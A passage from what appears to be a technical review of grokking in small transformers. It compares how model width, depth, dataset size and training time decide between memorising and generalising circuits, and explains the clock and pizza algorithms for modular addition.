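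Part of the slowdown may occur because chance correlations that help networks learn from small samples weaken in larger ones. So and colleagues tested this on a rule that sets each cell in a row to 1 when exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Across all inputs, neither neighbour alone predicts the result, but in a small sample one of them may correlate weakly with it by chance. When the researchers trained networks on large datasets of rows with 13 to 15 ones out of 20, which creates such correlations, the networks learned the rule faster, even when tested on ordinary rows.

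When a sweep over dataset size uses a fixed number of updates, held-out accuracy can be low at both extremes. The network memorises if it has too few examples, and may not have finished learning anything if it has too many. Only training accuracy distinguishes the two cases.

### One width at a time

The ungrokking experiments give good evidence that the costs of memorising and generalising cross as the data grow. But every network had width 128, so the experiments cannot show whether extra width lowers one cost more than the other, which a crossover capacity in cost requires. Bi and colleagues enlarged the task for a fixed network, which makes the network smaller relative to its task but also changes the number of answers and the time needed to learn them. Testing whether capacity changes where the costs cross requires experiments that change the model itself, as Song and Ye did when they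 varied the number of parameters along with the prime.

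## Experiments that change the size of the model

Changing a network's width can affect whether it can implement a circuit, how quickly it learns the circuit, and how many resources the circuit needs. These can all change at once, so the main difficulty in an experiment that varies width is working out which of them caused the result.

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, first showed that grokking can appear across model sizes as well as over training time. They trained two-layer transformers of different widths on division mod 97 for 400,000 steps each. As width increased, the final held-out loss fell, rose steeply around the width at which networks could fit the training data, then fell again. They call this model-wise grokking.

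Davies and colleagues propose that a network learns several patterns at different speeds. In division, it quickly learns that zero divided by anything is zero, then memorises the training answers, and only later learns the general rule. They suggest that adding parameters takes a network through this sequence much as adding training steps does. Their settings make learning speed a likelier explanation than weight decay favouring circuits with smaller weights. At each step, their optimiser, AdamW, shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate (0.001) times the weight decay (0.00001). Over the whole run, this alone would shrink a weight by only 0.4%, too little to decide which circuit survives.

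### Less data at greater width

Huang and colleagues extended the circuit-efficiency account to networks of different widths. They trained one-layer transformers with four attention heads on addition mod 113, using AdamW and 11 seeds for each setting. In one sweep, they tested seven widths from 32 to 64 on training sets of 2,000 to 4,000 pairs. Every network soon reached perfect training accuracy. Networks of width 64 needed about 3,000 pairs to reach near-perfect held-out accuracy, while networks of width 32 needed about 4,000.

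At each width, held-out accuracy was intermediate over a range of dataset sizes spanning about 1,000 pairs. Huang and colleagues put the critical dataset size for width 64 at about 3,000 pairs, the top of the range for that width. If the memorising and generalising circuits are equally efficient where accuracy is intermediate, as in the theory of Varma and colleagues, a figure nearer 2,500 would be more accurate.

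Huang and colleagues also measured how much a network can memorise. They gave random labels to all 12,769 pairs, with the same label for (a, b) and (b, a), and recorded how many each network learned. Wider networks learned more, and the results hardly varied across three seeds.

### Four regimes

A wider network can memorise more data and needs less data to generalise. When these two amounts are plotted against width, their curves cross and divide the combinations of width and dataset size into four regimes.

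| Regime | Amount of training data | Course of training | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | More than the network can memorise | It memorises part of the data, then training and held-out accuracy rise together | Width 8, 3,000 pairs |
| Ungrokking | Little enough to memorise, and below the critical size | Training accuracy is perfect and held-out accuracy stays near zero | Width 32, 2,600 pairs |
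| Semi-grokking | Close to the critical size | Held-out accuracy rises late and stops partway | Width 32, 3,000 pairs |
| Grokking | Little enough to memorise, but above the critical size | Held-out accuracy rises late to near 100% | Width 64, 3,000 pairs |

Varma and colleagues used "ungrokking" for networks that lost an ability to generalise, whereas these networks started from random weights and never generalised.

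Progression and grokking both involve late generalisation, but probably for different reasons. A network of width 8 cannot store 3,000 answers, so its training loss stays high until it learns something about the rule. A network of width 64 has already fitted the data by the time it learns the rule, which helps mainly by letting it use smaller weights. The weight norm rose as the narrow networks generalised and fell as the wide ones generalised, which supports this distinction. Progression was less reliable than grokking and did not occur with every seed.

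### One dataset size, fifteen widths

Huang and colleagues trained networks of fifteen widths, from 4 to 100, on 2,600 pairs. Among the narrowest networks, held-out accuracy rose with width, because a slightly larger network could learn more of the rule but still could not memorise all the training pairs. Accuracy then fell, and was zero from width 24 to width 40. It recovered only partly in wider networks, and even those of width 100 did not fully grok.

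This pattern is double descent, in which held-out error falls, rises and falls again as a model grows. With 3,000 pairs, accuracy dipped between widths 28 and 36 but did not reach zero, while with 4,000 or 5,000 pairs it rose steadily with width. So whether a larger network generalises better depends on which two widths an experimenter compares and how much data they use.

The networks' zero accuracy on held-out pairs also suggests that they memorised each ordered pair separately. If the 2,600 training pairs were a random sample, a network that stored them without regard to order would get about 20% of the held-out pairs right, because it would have seen their mirror images in training. The random-label test gave mirrored pairs the same label, so it may overestimate how many pairs the networks could store in ordinary training.

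To test the framework, Huang and colleagues replaced a + b with (a + b)², still mod 113. They expected a harder rule to raise the critical dataset size while leaving memorisation unchanged, which would widen the range of widths where networks only memorise. With 3,000 pairs the dip became deeper, and accuracy fell to zero at width 24. But squaring also makes the answers easier to memorise. Only 57 of the 113 numbers are squares mod 113, so each answer carries about 5.8 bits instead of 6.8. Easier memorisation and a harder rule would both deepen the dip, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

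### Adding answers that have no rule

Language models have to learn facts and rules at the same time. Huang and colleagues imitated this by training networks on 3,000 addition pairs together with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction pairs with random labels. The networks ranged from one layer of width 64 to eight layers of width 1,024. They trained each network three times and reported the best result.

Held-out accuracy on addition stayed near zero until the networks were about 1,570 times larger than the networks that could learn addition when trained on it alone. The largest network has about 1,600 times as many parameters as the smallest by a rough count, so 1,570 seems to be the ratio between those two sizes.

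Huang and colleagues attribute the delay to limited capacity. No generalising circuit can produce the random answers, so a network must keep memorising them, and only a large network has parameters left over for the rule. But storage alone cannot account for a factor this large. Song and Ye estimate that a network stores 0.785 bits per parameter, so about 78,000 parameters could hold all 9,000 answers, whereas the largest networks had around 100 million. Doubling the number of random answers also had little effect on the network size required.

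Interference between the tasks is a better explanation. When Huang and colleagues split the feed-forward layer into one part for addition and another for the random answers, networks learned addition at much smaller sizes.

The amount of addition data may matter too, because 3,000 pairs is barely enough for a network of width 64 even without a second task. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* reports a failure that seemed to come from the model's size but came from too little data. A transformer with about 12,000 parameters failed to learn (a·b + c·d) mod 10 with all ten seeds when trained on about 8% of the inputs, but learned it almost perfectly when trained on 40%. More addition pairs might have allowed much smaller networks to generalise in the mixed experiment.

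### Final preference or training time?

Huang and colleagues identified circuits by held-out accuracy alone. An accuracy of 50% could come from a mixture of memorising and generalising, or from a single circuit that computes the rule imprecisely. Imprecision seems especially likely at width 8, where a network has little room for either circuit. The generalising circuit in a narrow network might therefore differ from the one in a wide network, and accuracy would not reveal the difference.

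The thresholds raise a more serious problem, because a width-128 network trained by Varma and colleagues eventually generalised from only 1,532 pairs. Its greater width can explain part of the gap. But if each doubling of width cuts the data needed by a quarter, as it did between widths 32 and 64, this network would still need about 2,250 pairs.

Training time could explain much of the rest. The run with 1,532 pairs took 18 million epochs to generalise, while Huang and colleagues describe changes within tens of thousands of epochs. Grokking takes longer with less data, and Song and Ye found that larger networks learn the rule faster. If training time is limited, wider networks would therefore appear to need less data even if width did not affect the final balance between the circuits.

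The dip at 2,600 pairs could also occur without a change in which circuit training eventually favours. A very narrow network cannot memorise the data, so it has to keep learning. A slightly wider one memorises the data, which leaves only weak pressure to switch to the generalising circuit, and a much wider one may make the switch sooner. The falling weight norm at width 64 suggests that the generalising circuit is more efficient at that width, but Huang and colleagues did not measure each circuit's efficiency at different widths.

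Repeating Varma and colleagues' ungrokking test at several widths would separate the effect of the resources each circuit needs from the effect of how quickly it is learned. An experimenter could train networks of widths 32 and 64 on the whole table, continue training both on the same 2,600 pairs, and see whether only the narrower one returned to memorising.

### When the smallest model does best

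Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, report what looks like the opposite effect of size. They trained character-level transformers on 196 sums and differences of single digits and held out the four that contain both 5 and 7 (5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5) for testing. The models answered each test expression ten times.

| Parameters | Correct answers on withheld expressions | Capital cities recalled in a separate test |
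|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 | 40 of 40 | 8% |
| About 5,300 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| About 20,000 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.6 million | 0 of 40 | 100% |

The parameter counts are for the arithmetic task. In the separate test, models had to memorise 50 statements about capital cities. When Barron and White trained models on arithmetic and capitals together, no model solved the withheld expressions, and the smallest did badly on both tasks.

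The paper concludes that small models have to learn the structure of arithmetic because they cannot memorise the examples. But the smallest model did not learn general arithmetic. On problems with numbers up to 19, excluding those with only single-digit numbers, it got every addition wrong and fewer than 5% of the subtractions right. It may have filled a gap in a familiar table from neighbouring entries such as 5 + 6 and 5 + 8.

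The model may also have been large enough to memorise the answers. Sums and differences of single digits each have 19 possible values, so storing 196 answers takes at most about 830 bits. By Song and Ye's estimate, the model's 1,460 parameters could store about 1,150 bits. That estimate comes from a somewhat different architecture, but the model may have had room for the whole table and still learned the pattern because it could do so faster than it could memorise the answers. Song and Ye saw this in small networks trained on modular division.

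The evidence is also thin. Forty correct answers represent only four test items, and Barron and White don't report repeating the experiment over many seeds. They evaluated each model every 250 iterations, including on the withheld expressions, and reported its best score. The larger models had the same advantage and still failed, so this cannot explain the whole difference. But small networks are erratic. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, changing only the number of processor threads, which alters how sums are rounded, reversed the outcome of 49 of 300 runs.

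### What depth makes possible

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that depth can set an exact limit on an algorithm. (The lead author is Qilin Ye, not the Hanming Ye of the work on learning times.) The network is given a graph, which is a set of points with links between some of them, and must decide for every pair of points whether a path connects them.

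In the simplified transformer that Ye and colleagues analyse, L layers can check whether a path of up to 3^L links joins two points in a graph. Let A be a table whose entry for two points is 1 if they are linked or identical and 0 otherwise. The entry for two points in A^k is positive exactly when a path of at most k links joins them. One attention layer can multiply three copies of its input table, so the first layer can turn A into A³ and the second can turn A³ into A⁹. If the weights cannot be negative, no choice of weights handles every graph with paths longer than 3^L links. Trained networks, whose weights could be negative, were reliable up to about 9 links with two layers and about 27 with three, as predicted.

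The network can instead use a rule of thumb that calls two points connected if both have many links. Ye and colleagues show that, under certain symmetry conditions, the weights split into one part that follows paths and another that counts links. Training on graphs whose paths are short enough for the network to follow strengthens the path-following part. If those graphs contain separate groups of points, training also weakens the link-counting part, because it falsely connects points in different groups. Connected graphs with longer paths strengthen the link-counting part, because the network can't follow paths far enough to get every pair right.

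Accuracy on held-out random graphs did not reveal which method a network used. Standard two-layer transformers trained on random graphs of 20 points were almost perfect on new random graphs. They got almost none right when a graph consisted of two separate chains of ten points, even though no path in such a graph exceeds the limit of nine links. Removing graphs with paths longer than nine links from the training data largely fixed this. Training only on very short paths did not fix it, because the networks then failed on longer paths.

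Making the networks deeper did not fix the problem either, which is hard to explain by saying they could not represent the algorithm. No path among 20 points has more than 19 links, so three layers should be enough for every training graph. The theory covers a simplified network under restrictive assumptions, and evidently a standard transformer does not always learn an algorithm it can represent.

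### Whether the results conflict

Barron and White's results resemble the left half of the curve for 2,600 pairs, where a very narrow network partly generalises and a somewhat wider one only memorises. The right half suggests that much larger models should recover, but their 10.6-million-parameter model did not, even after 1.5 million iterations. That run was a poor test of recovery because, with a learning rate of at most 0.000001 and a weight decay of 0.1, weight decay alone would have shrunk the weights by only about 14% in total. At the settings Varma and colleagues normally used, the same shrinkage takes about 150 steps.

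Weak regularisation does not explain why the models with 5,300 and 20,000 parameters failed. Barron and White retrained them with a weight decay of 0.1 and an initial learning rate of 0.01, enough to remove unused weights almost completely, and the models still failed. They may have failed because the task is too small. Varma and colleagues point out that when there are few possible inputs, even the full dataset may be too small to make the generalising circuit more efficient than the memorising one. A table of 196 short answers might be more efficient than a circuit for arithmetic at any model width.

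The choice of held-out data also makes the arithmetic test harder. Huang and colleagues held out pairs from a table of numbers, so the training data could include a held-out sum with its numbers in reverse order. Barron and White withheld both orders of a single combination, so a model could not find the answer by knowing that order does not matter. In the graph experiments, the revealing test used a different kind of graph. A model can succeed on one of these tests and fail on another without any change in its internal algorithm.

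The results on graphs concern depth, which is a different kind of capacity from width. Extra depth extends the range of inputs that the exact algorithm can handle, whereas extra width makes memorising easier. The results therefore don't conflict if a larger model relies more on memory in one experiment and is capable of a better algorithm in another.

In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that larger models trained on text needed more data before they generalised, the reverse of the trend on modular addition. They produced grokking by rescaling the initial weights and the weight decay. Large initial weights can make a network more likely to memorise its training data while its features barely change, which is easier in a wide network. Text also lacks a single compact rule that answers every held-out example, whereas modular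 addition has one. Either difference might reverse the trend. Varying the initial scale and the width together on modular addition would show whether initialisation alone is enough to do so.

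## Predicting the model size at which one circuit overtakes another

Training networks of several sizes and comparing the results doesn't easily show whether a circuit won because it was learned faster or because it needed smaller weights. Song and Ye measured speed on its own. They timed how long networks of each size took to memorise and how long they took to learn a rule, then checked whether grokking begins at the size where memorising becomes faster than learning the rule. That size is a crossover capacity in speed, and it can be calculated for networks that nobody has trained.

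### What Song and Ye measured

The networks were two-layer transformers with one attention head, and they learned division modulo a prime p from half of the table. Song and Ye changed their size only through the width d, which gives

P = 32d² + (2p + 9)d

parameters, or about 246,000 for a width of 84 at p = 113.

Their measure of capacity comes from Morris and colleagues (2026), in *How much can language models memorize?*, who separate what a model stores about its particular training data from what it learns about the process that produced the data. For n randomly labelled examples with V possible labels, the amount stored is

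stored bits = sum over examples of [ log₂ V + log₂ (probability given to the correct label) ]

At p = 113 the vocabulary has 115 entries (113 numbers, the operator and the equals sign), so each label holds 6.85 bits. A network has stored 5.85 bits of a label if it gives the correct answer a probability of one half, and none if it spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary. Song and Ye trained networks of six widths on random datasets of increasing size and recorded the most each width could store. This maximum rose by 0.785 bits for each added parameter. The largest network had only about 21,000 parameters, so applying this figure to larger networks is an extrapolation.

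The second quantity is dataset complexity, K = n log₂ V, the number of bits in the training labels if they followed no rule. Dividing K by the network's capacity gives the capacity fraction, f = K / (0.785P), which is the share of that capacity the network would need to memorise every label.

The other two quantities are times, measured in epochs. The memorisation time T_mem is how long a network takes to reach 99% training accuracy on random labels, with as many examples as the division task has. The generalisation time T_gen is how long it takes to reach 99% held-out accuracy on division. A network may also memorise some answers while it learns to divide, so T_gen does not isolate the time needed to learn the rule.

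Song and Ye place the onset of grokking at the smallest network in which all ten random seeds reach 99% training accuracy at least one epoch before 98% held-out accuracy. At p = 113 and width 62, the shortest gap among the ten seeds was two epochs, whereas grokking became famous for delays of thousands of epochs.

### Room to memorise does not start grokking

The size needed to store the training set, about 55,000 parameters at p = 113, poorly predicts the model size at which grokking begins, because networks well above it still generalised without delay. No fixed multiple of the storage size matches the onset across primes either, since the storage size grows about 2.2-fold between p = 97 and p = 139, while the observed onset grew about 3.1-fold.

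The size at which the two times cross predicts the onset better. In small networks T_gen is shorter than T_mem, and both fall as networks grow, but T_mem falls faster. Across ten primes, the measured crossing size had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the observed onset, which means only one neighbouring pair of primes was out of order. This correlation is not strong evidence by itself, because anything that rises steadily with p would probably rank the primes well. The stronger evidence is that adding the crossing size to a statistical model based on the prime alone, or on storage size alone, greatly improved its fit to the onsets, while adding the prime to a model based on the crossing size made no detectable difference.

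The test is not fully independent because T_gen and the onset come from the same record of held-out accuracy, using thresholds of 99% and 98%, respectively. It shows that the two times explain the onset well, but not that anyone could have predicted the onset without training the networks on division.

### How far off the forecast is

The observed onset was typically 32% below the crossing. A likely reason is that random labels overstate how hard the real training answers are to fit, because a network that has learned part of the rule gets some of those answers right without storing them. Requiring all ten seeds to show a delay cannot explain the gap, because a stricter requirement would move the onset to larger networks.

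The gap also changes with the training settings. Song and Ye repeated the comparison with four or five seeds per setting and found these typical ratios:

| Setting | Primes with a usable comparison | Observed onset as a share of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment (division, half the table, weight decay 1.0) | 10 of 10 | 68% |
| Weight decay 0.3 | 6 of 6 | 40% |
| Weight decay 0.01 | 3 of 6 | 22% |
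| 40% of the table | 5 of 5 | 60% |
| 30% of the table | 5 of 5 | 45% |
| Addition | 5 of 5 | 41% |
| Multiplication | 5 of 5 | 40% |

Within most of these settings, the crossing still ranked the primes correctly or nearly so, but predicting an actual size requires recalibrating the forecast for each setting. Only 2 of 25 combinations gave both a crossing and an onset when depth varied, and only 5 of 15 did when the scale of the initial weights varied, so neither result is conclusive. The missing evidence on initial scale matters because, under the lazy-to-rich account of grokking, that setting should have the largest effect.

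The ratios for addition and multiplication may be low because a memorising network can use one stored answer for both orders of a sum or product, which leaves about 25% fewer answers to store from a random half of the table. Under the laws that Song and Ye fitted for division at p = 113, storing 25% fewer answers lowers the crossing by about a third, which is close to the difference between these operations and division. They did not test this explanation, and using fewer seeds would also have made the onset look earlier.

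### A worked forecast

Song and Ye summarised the two times with fitted formulas:

T_gen = 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11)

T_mem = 2.94 × e^(15.5f)

For p = 113, half of the table holds 6,328 examples, so K = 6,328 × 6.85, or about 43,300 bits. The capacity fraction is then f = 55,200/P, and the formulas become

T_gen = 9.47 × 10⁷ × P^(−1.11)

T_mem = 2.94 × e^(855,000/P)

| Parameters | Width | Capacity fraction | T_mem (epochs) | T_gen (epochs) |
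|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 65 | 0.37 | 881 | 170 |
| 200,000 | 75 | 0.28 | 212 | 124 |
| 243,000 | 84 | 0.23 | 99 | 99 |
| 300,000 | 93 | 0.18 | 51 | 79 |
| 500,000 | 121 | 0.11 | 16 | 45 |

The curves cross at about 243,000 parameters, a size at which the training set would fill less than a quarter of the network's capacity. Doubling the network from 150,000 to 300,000 parameters cuts memorisation time 17-fold but generalisation time only about twofold, so the crossing point depends mostly on the memorisation curve.

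The delay actually began in much smaller networks. Those of width 62, with about 138,000 parameters, already showed it with every seed. Across the ten primes, the delay typically began at a parameter count 46% below the point where the fitted formulas cross, a larger gap than for the measured curves. Reducing 243,000 by 46% gives about 130,000, which is consistent with the result at width 62.

The forecast also depends on how the experimenter measures training accuracy. Song and Ye measured it from the predictions the network made during each epoch, with dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) still active. Scoring the network after each epoch without dropout made memorisation look 2 to 14 times faster. If T_mem were four times shorter at every size, the crossing at p = 113 would fall to about 159,000 parameters.

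Song and Ye offer a partial explanation for the exponential in T_mem. Suppose each of n stored examples blocks c directions in which the weights could otherwise move. If the blocked directions are random, the expected share of an attempted update that survives all n examples is

(1 − c/P)^n ≈ e^(−nc/P)

If learning time is inversely proportional to that share, it grows exponentially with the amount of stored information per parameter. Taking c as the number of wrong answers gives an exponent of about 13 at p = 113, compared with the fitted value of 15.5, but they chose this value of c after seeing the data. Training on the whole dataset at every step also cut the measured exponent from 17.6 to 7.2, so the exponent depends on the training procedure as well as the network.

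### The limit near p = 168

A larger prime means more answers to memorise, so a network must be larger to memorise them quickly, and at that size it may also generalise quickly. In the fitted formulas for p = 113, the size that most favours memorising relative to generalising is about 770,000 parameters, where memorising takes 9 epochs and generalising takes 28. For p = 199, that size is about 2.7 million parameters, where memorising still takes 9 epochs but generalising takes only 5. The memorising and generalising curves stop crossing at p ≈ 168, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193. Above that value, the formulas predict that no network of any size will grok consistently.

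Song and Ye tested this on larger primes and found that the range of sizes with consistent grokking did shrink. At p = 193, 197 and 199, no size they tried showed a delay with all ten seeds. But there were five exceptions beyond the predicted limit, three at p = 173 and one each at 181 and 191. Requiring a delay in every seed also excludes some grokking. At p = 197 and width 316, eight of the ten seeds showed a delay, though it lasted only one or two epochs.

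A more specific prediction from the formulas was that grokking would return at p = 197 with less training data, because using less of the table reduces the load on memory. It did, starting at about 760,000 parameters with 40% of the table, 214,000 with 30% and 107,000 with 25%.

The exact limit is less reliable than the trend. It depends on how fast generalisation time falls in networks of nearly two million parameters, but the fit for p = 113 used networks of about 20,000 to 250,000. When Song and Ye measured both times directly at six primes from 173 to 197, the averages crossed at all six, although the formulas predict no crossing there.

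Other measurements suggest that the benefit of size levels off. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* reports that doubling the width of networks without attention, at widths of 128 to 512, shortened generalisation time by a factor of only about 1.2. Song and Ye's formula gives a factor of about 4.5 for a doubling from width 84. Yet in their own single runs at widths of 64 to 512, generalisation time fell even more slowly with width than in the networks without attention. Their formula may therefore hold only for small networks.

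If generalisation time fell at the slower published rate from 100,000 parameters upwards, the crossing at p = 113 would move only from 243,000 to about 195,000 parameters, but the limit on p would move from 168 to somewhere around 10,000. Uncertainty about the rate therefore affects a forecast of where grokking disappears much more than a forecast of where it starts.

### First to form or last to survive

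These forecasts are about which circuit forms first. Song and Ye stopped each run once training and held-out accuracy had both reached 99%, so networks both smaller and larger than the crossover size generalised. A network with 500,000 parameters that memorises first may end training with the same circuit as a network with 100,000 parameters that never memorises.

In the theory of circuit efficiency, weight decay cancels out of the comparison between two circuits' weight penalties, but it changes how fast the circuits form. In Song and Ye's networks, generalisation time was roughly proportional to one over the square root of weight decay, so quadrupling weight decay roughly halved the time.

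Comparing two separate times also oversimplifies the race, because the generalising circuit can start growing while the network is still memorising. Every nonzero number modulo p is a power of a single base number, so division becomes subtraction of exponents, which a network can do with periodic patterns much like those it uses for addition. In one network of width 128, the patterns that would later dominate had grown by epoch 40 to twice the share they would have if all patterns were equally strong. Training accuracy didn't reach 99% until epoch 55, and held-out accuracy reached 99% at epoch 95.

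Song and Ye confirmed that trained networks rely on these patterns. In ten networks of width 128, removing the four to nine strongest patterns from the output weights cut median accuracy from 99.5% to 53%, while keeping only those patterns preserved 94%. Removing the same number of other patterns, chosen at random, made almost no difference. All ten networks were larger than the onset size for their prime, so the experiment doesn't show whether the smaller networks, which generalised immediately, use the same circuit.

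### Forecasting a crossover in cost

To predict which circuit will dominate after long training, an experimenter would have to measure the weight norm each circuit needs instead of the time it takes to learn. They could compare widths with the method Varma and colleagues used to compare dataset sizes. At each width, one group of networks would memorise a fixed number of random labels, and another would learn the real task from enough data to generalise.

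The experimenter can vary the weight decay within each group to get a range of logit sizes, then compare the two groups' weight norms at the same logit size. The predicted crossover capacity is the width at which these norms are equal. The experimenter could then check the prediction by running an ungrokking test at widths on both sides of it.

Variation between seeds would be the main practical problem. If the two squared norms differed by 8.5% at some width and varied by 10% between seeds, separating them by two standard errors would take about eleven networks of each kind at that width alone, and more at widths where the curves are closer together.

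Two generalising circuits, such as the clock and the pizza, would be harder to compare. Random labels prevent a network from learning any rule, but no choice of labels would allow one correct algorithm and exclude another. The experimenter would need to train many networks, examine their internals and keep those with only one of the two circuits. Changing the architecture to force the choice could bias the result. Zhong and colleagues explain that the clock has to multiply its inputs together, while the pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily. An architecture that made multiplication easier would therefore reduce the capacity the clock needs. It would also be better to compare the two circuits at equal loss than at equal logits for the correct answer, since they might score the wrong answers differently.

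No published study appears to have measured these costs across widths, either for a memorising circuit and a generalising one or for two generalising circuits. Researchers have therefore forecast a crossover capacity for speed but not yet for cost.

### Which measure of capacity to use

Morris and colleagues found that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, more than four times Song and Ye's figure. This difference alone does not affect the forecast, because the formula for T_mem depends only on the ratio of its exponent to the capacity per parameter. Refitting the same data with 3.6 bits per parameter would give an exponent of about 71 and the same crossing. Changing the capacity but keeping the exponent at 15.5 would move the predicted crossing from 243,000 parameters to about 32,000.

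A change in how capacity grows with size would matter more. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, report that the number of facts a one-layer transformer can memorise grows exponentially with its width. Each fact links a subject and a relation to an object, as in "Paris, capital of, France", but with the objects chosen at random. For each dataset they searched for the narrowest network that could learn every fact, tuning the training settings extensively and allowing up to 40,000 passes through the data. Their results fit

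d = 2.756 × log(N + 80.6) − 10.09

where N is the number of facts. Each extra unit of width thus allows about 44% more facts. A width of 9 was enough for 780 facts, and a width of about 17 for 24,960.

If capacity grew this way in the division task and everything else in the formulas stayed the same, the crossing at p = 113 would fall from width 84 to about width 16. Nearly every network able to learn division would then memorise first, contrary to what Song and Ye observed.

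The exponential growth depends on the vocabulary. Basareh and colleagues gave every subject and object its own token, so the table of token embeddings grew with the number of facts. For the largest dataset, this table held 99% of the model's parameters. Capacity levelled off at about 2.2 bits per parameter, counting all parameters. In modular arithmetic, p fixes the vocabulary, so widening the model adds no tokens.

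Another of their experiments is much closer to modular arithmetic. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 and varied the number of subjects and relations. With 9,216 subjects and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With 96 subjects and 96 relations, which form a square table like that of modular division, the network needed a width of 45. That network has about 33,600 parameters and stores about 60,700 bits, or 1.8 bits per parameter.

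That is still more than twice Song and Ye's figure, probably partly because the training differed. Song and Ye used the same dropout and strong weight decay throughout, whereas Basareh and colleagues tuned the settings for each dataset. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, they needed much wider networks. Capacity under ideal training better indicates whether a network can hold a lookup table at all, but a forecast of which circuit forms first should use capacity under the experiment's own training settings.

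Parameter count can also be misleading when depth varies. At a width of 8, going from one layer to sixteen raised the number of memorised facts from 730 to 4,850, a less than sevenfold increase for sixteen times as many layers. Deeper networks used more of their allotted training steps, so longer training might bring the increase closer to sixteenfold. Until someone tests this, a forecast calibrated on width is unreliable for networks that grow by adding layers.

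## Experiments where both algorithms are fully accurate

Zhong and colleagues found two algorithms, the clock and the pizza, in transformers trained on addition mod 59. They are the best-studied pair of fully accurate algorithms for the same task, and the change from one to the other comes closest to a switch that leaves the network's visible behavior unchanged.

### Two ways to add on a circle

Both algorithms place each number a on a circle, at the point

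E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/p

The whole number k is the frequency. It sets how far apart on the circle consecutive numbers lie.

The clock, which is the rotation algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described, adds the two angles:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

Every term multiplies a value from one input by a value from the other. Attention can do this, because it computes weights from one input and multiplies them by values from the other. The network then scores each candidate answer c:

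clock logit = cos w(a + b − c)

The pizza takes the average of the two points instead:

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

This midpoint lies on a line through the centre of the circle, at half the angle of the answer. All pairs with the same sum share one line, and the regions nearest to each line look like slices of a pizza. Since a midpoint can fall on either side of the centre, the network has to treat opposite directions alike while doubling the angle. It can do both with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU units together compute an absolute value. The result is

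pizza logit = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

On a twelve-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. The table shows the calculation of 10 + 3, using the simplest version of the absolute-value step.

| Step | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Points for 10 and 3 | (0.50, −0.87) and (0, 1) | (0.50, −0.87) and (0, 1) |
| Combine them | Multiply: (0.87, 0.50) | Average: (0.25, 0.07) |
| Double the angle | Not needed | (0.18, 0.09) |
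| Resulting angle | 30° | 27° |
| Logits for answers 0, 1 and 2 | 0.87, 1.00, 0.87 | 0.18, 0.21, 0.17 |

For 10 + 3, both methods give 1, but the pizza method does so by a much smaller margin. The numbers 10 and 3 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint lies near the centre. The sum 0 + 1 has the same answer, but its midpoint is almost four times as far from the centre, which gives larger logits. The pizza method fails on exactly opposite pairs because their midpoints all fall on the centre, even when their answers differ. For example, 9 + 3 gives 0 and 10 + 4 gives 2, but both pairs have the same midpoint.

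No two numbers are exactly opposite when p is odd, but some nearly are. With p = 59, the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| can fall to 0.027. Networks compensate by running the same algorithm on several circles with different frequencies. The pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely had main circles with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 26, the factors on these circles are 0.03, 0.53 and 0.34, so the network can still get the answer from the second and third circles.

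The same network also had three helper circles at double the main frequencies. A helper circle contributes −cos(w(a − b)) × cos w(a + b − c), where w is the main circle's frequency, so it supports the right answer where the main circle is weakest. By the end of training, removing all three helpers lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%.

### Telling the algorithms apart

Zhong and colleagues defined two diagnostics that a program can compute for any trained network. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly the two inputs affect the logits. It is the cosine similarity between the gradients of the logit for an answer c with respect to E_a and E_b, averaged over 100 random combinations of a, b and c.

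The pizza algorithm depends on the inputs only through their sum, so the two directions are the same and the average cosine is 1. In an ideal clock algorithm, the logit formula gives directions at angles w(c − b) and w(c − a). The cosine between them is cos w(a − b), which averages to zero over all pairs.

Distance irrelevance measures how little the logit on the correct answer depends on the difference a − b:

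distance irrelevance = (average spread among pairs with the same difference) / (spread among all pairs)

Here "spread" means the standard deviation. In an ideal pizza, pairs with the same difference have identical correct logits, so distance irrelevance is 0. In an ideal clock, all correct logits are the same, so the ratio is zero divided by zero. A high value in a real clock network therefore comes from small imperfections unrelated to a − b. This makes distance irrelevance a test for the pizza more than for the clock. Zhong and colleagues use it that way, and they use gradient symmetricity to rule out the clock.

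| | Constant attention (pizza) | Ordinary attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The clock example scores 33.4%, well above the ideal clock's zero, which suggests that the network is not a pure clock. The other example's near-perfect score is partly due to its architecture, because with constant attention the network can distinguish its two inputs only through a side path that carries the second one forward unchanged.

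The logits give stronger evidence. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the pizza network at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits, and the clock formula about 75%. With one circle left, the network's accuracy fell to 33% overall and to zero at particular values of a − b. The clock network's accuracy in the same test did not depend on a − b. In another network, which had no attention, they traced the angle-doubling step through the weights of 44 hidden units. *Modular addition without black-boxes (2024)* points out that elsewhere Zhong and colleagues confirmed this step only by listing its outputs for every input.

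### The sweep over width and attention

To find out what decides between the algorithms, Zhong and colleagues varied the width of one-layer transformers from 32 to 512 and also varied how much of the attention mechanism was active. They replaced each attention matrix M with

αM + (1 − α)J

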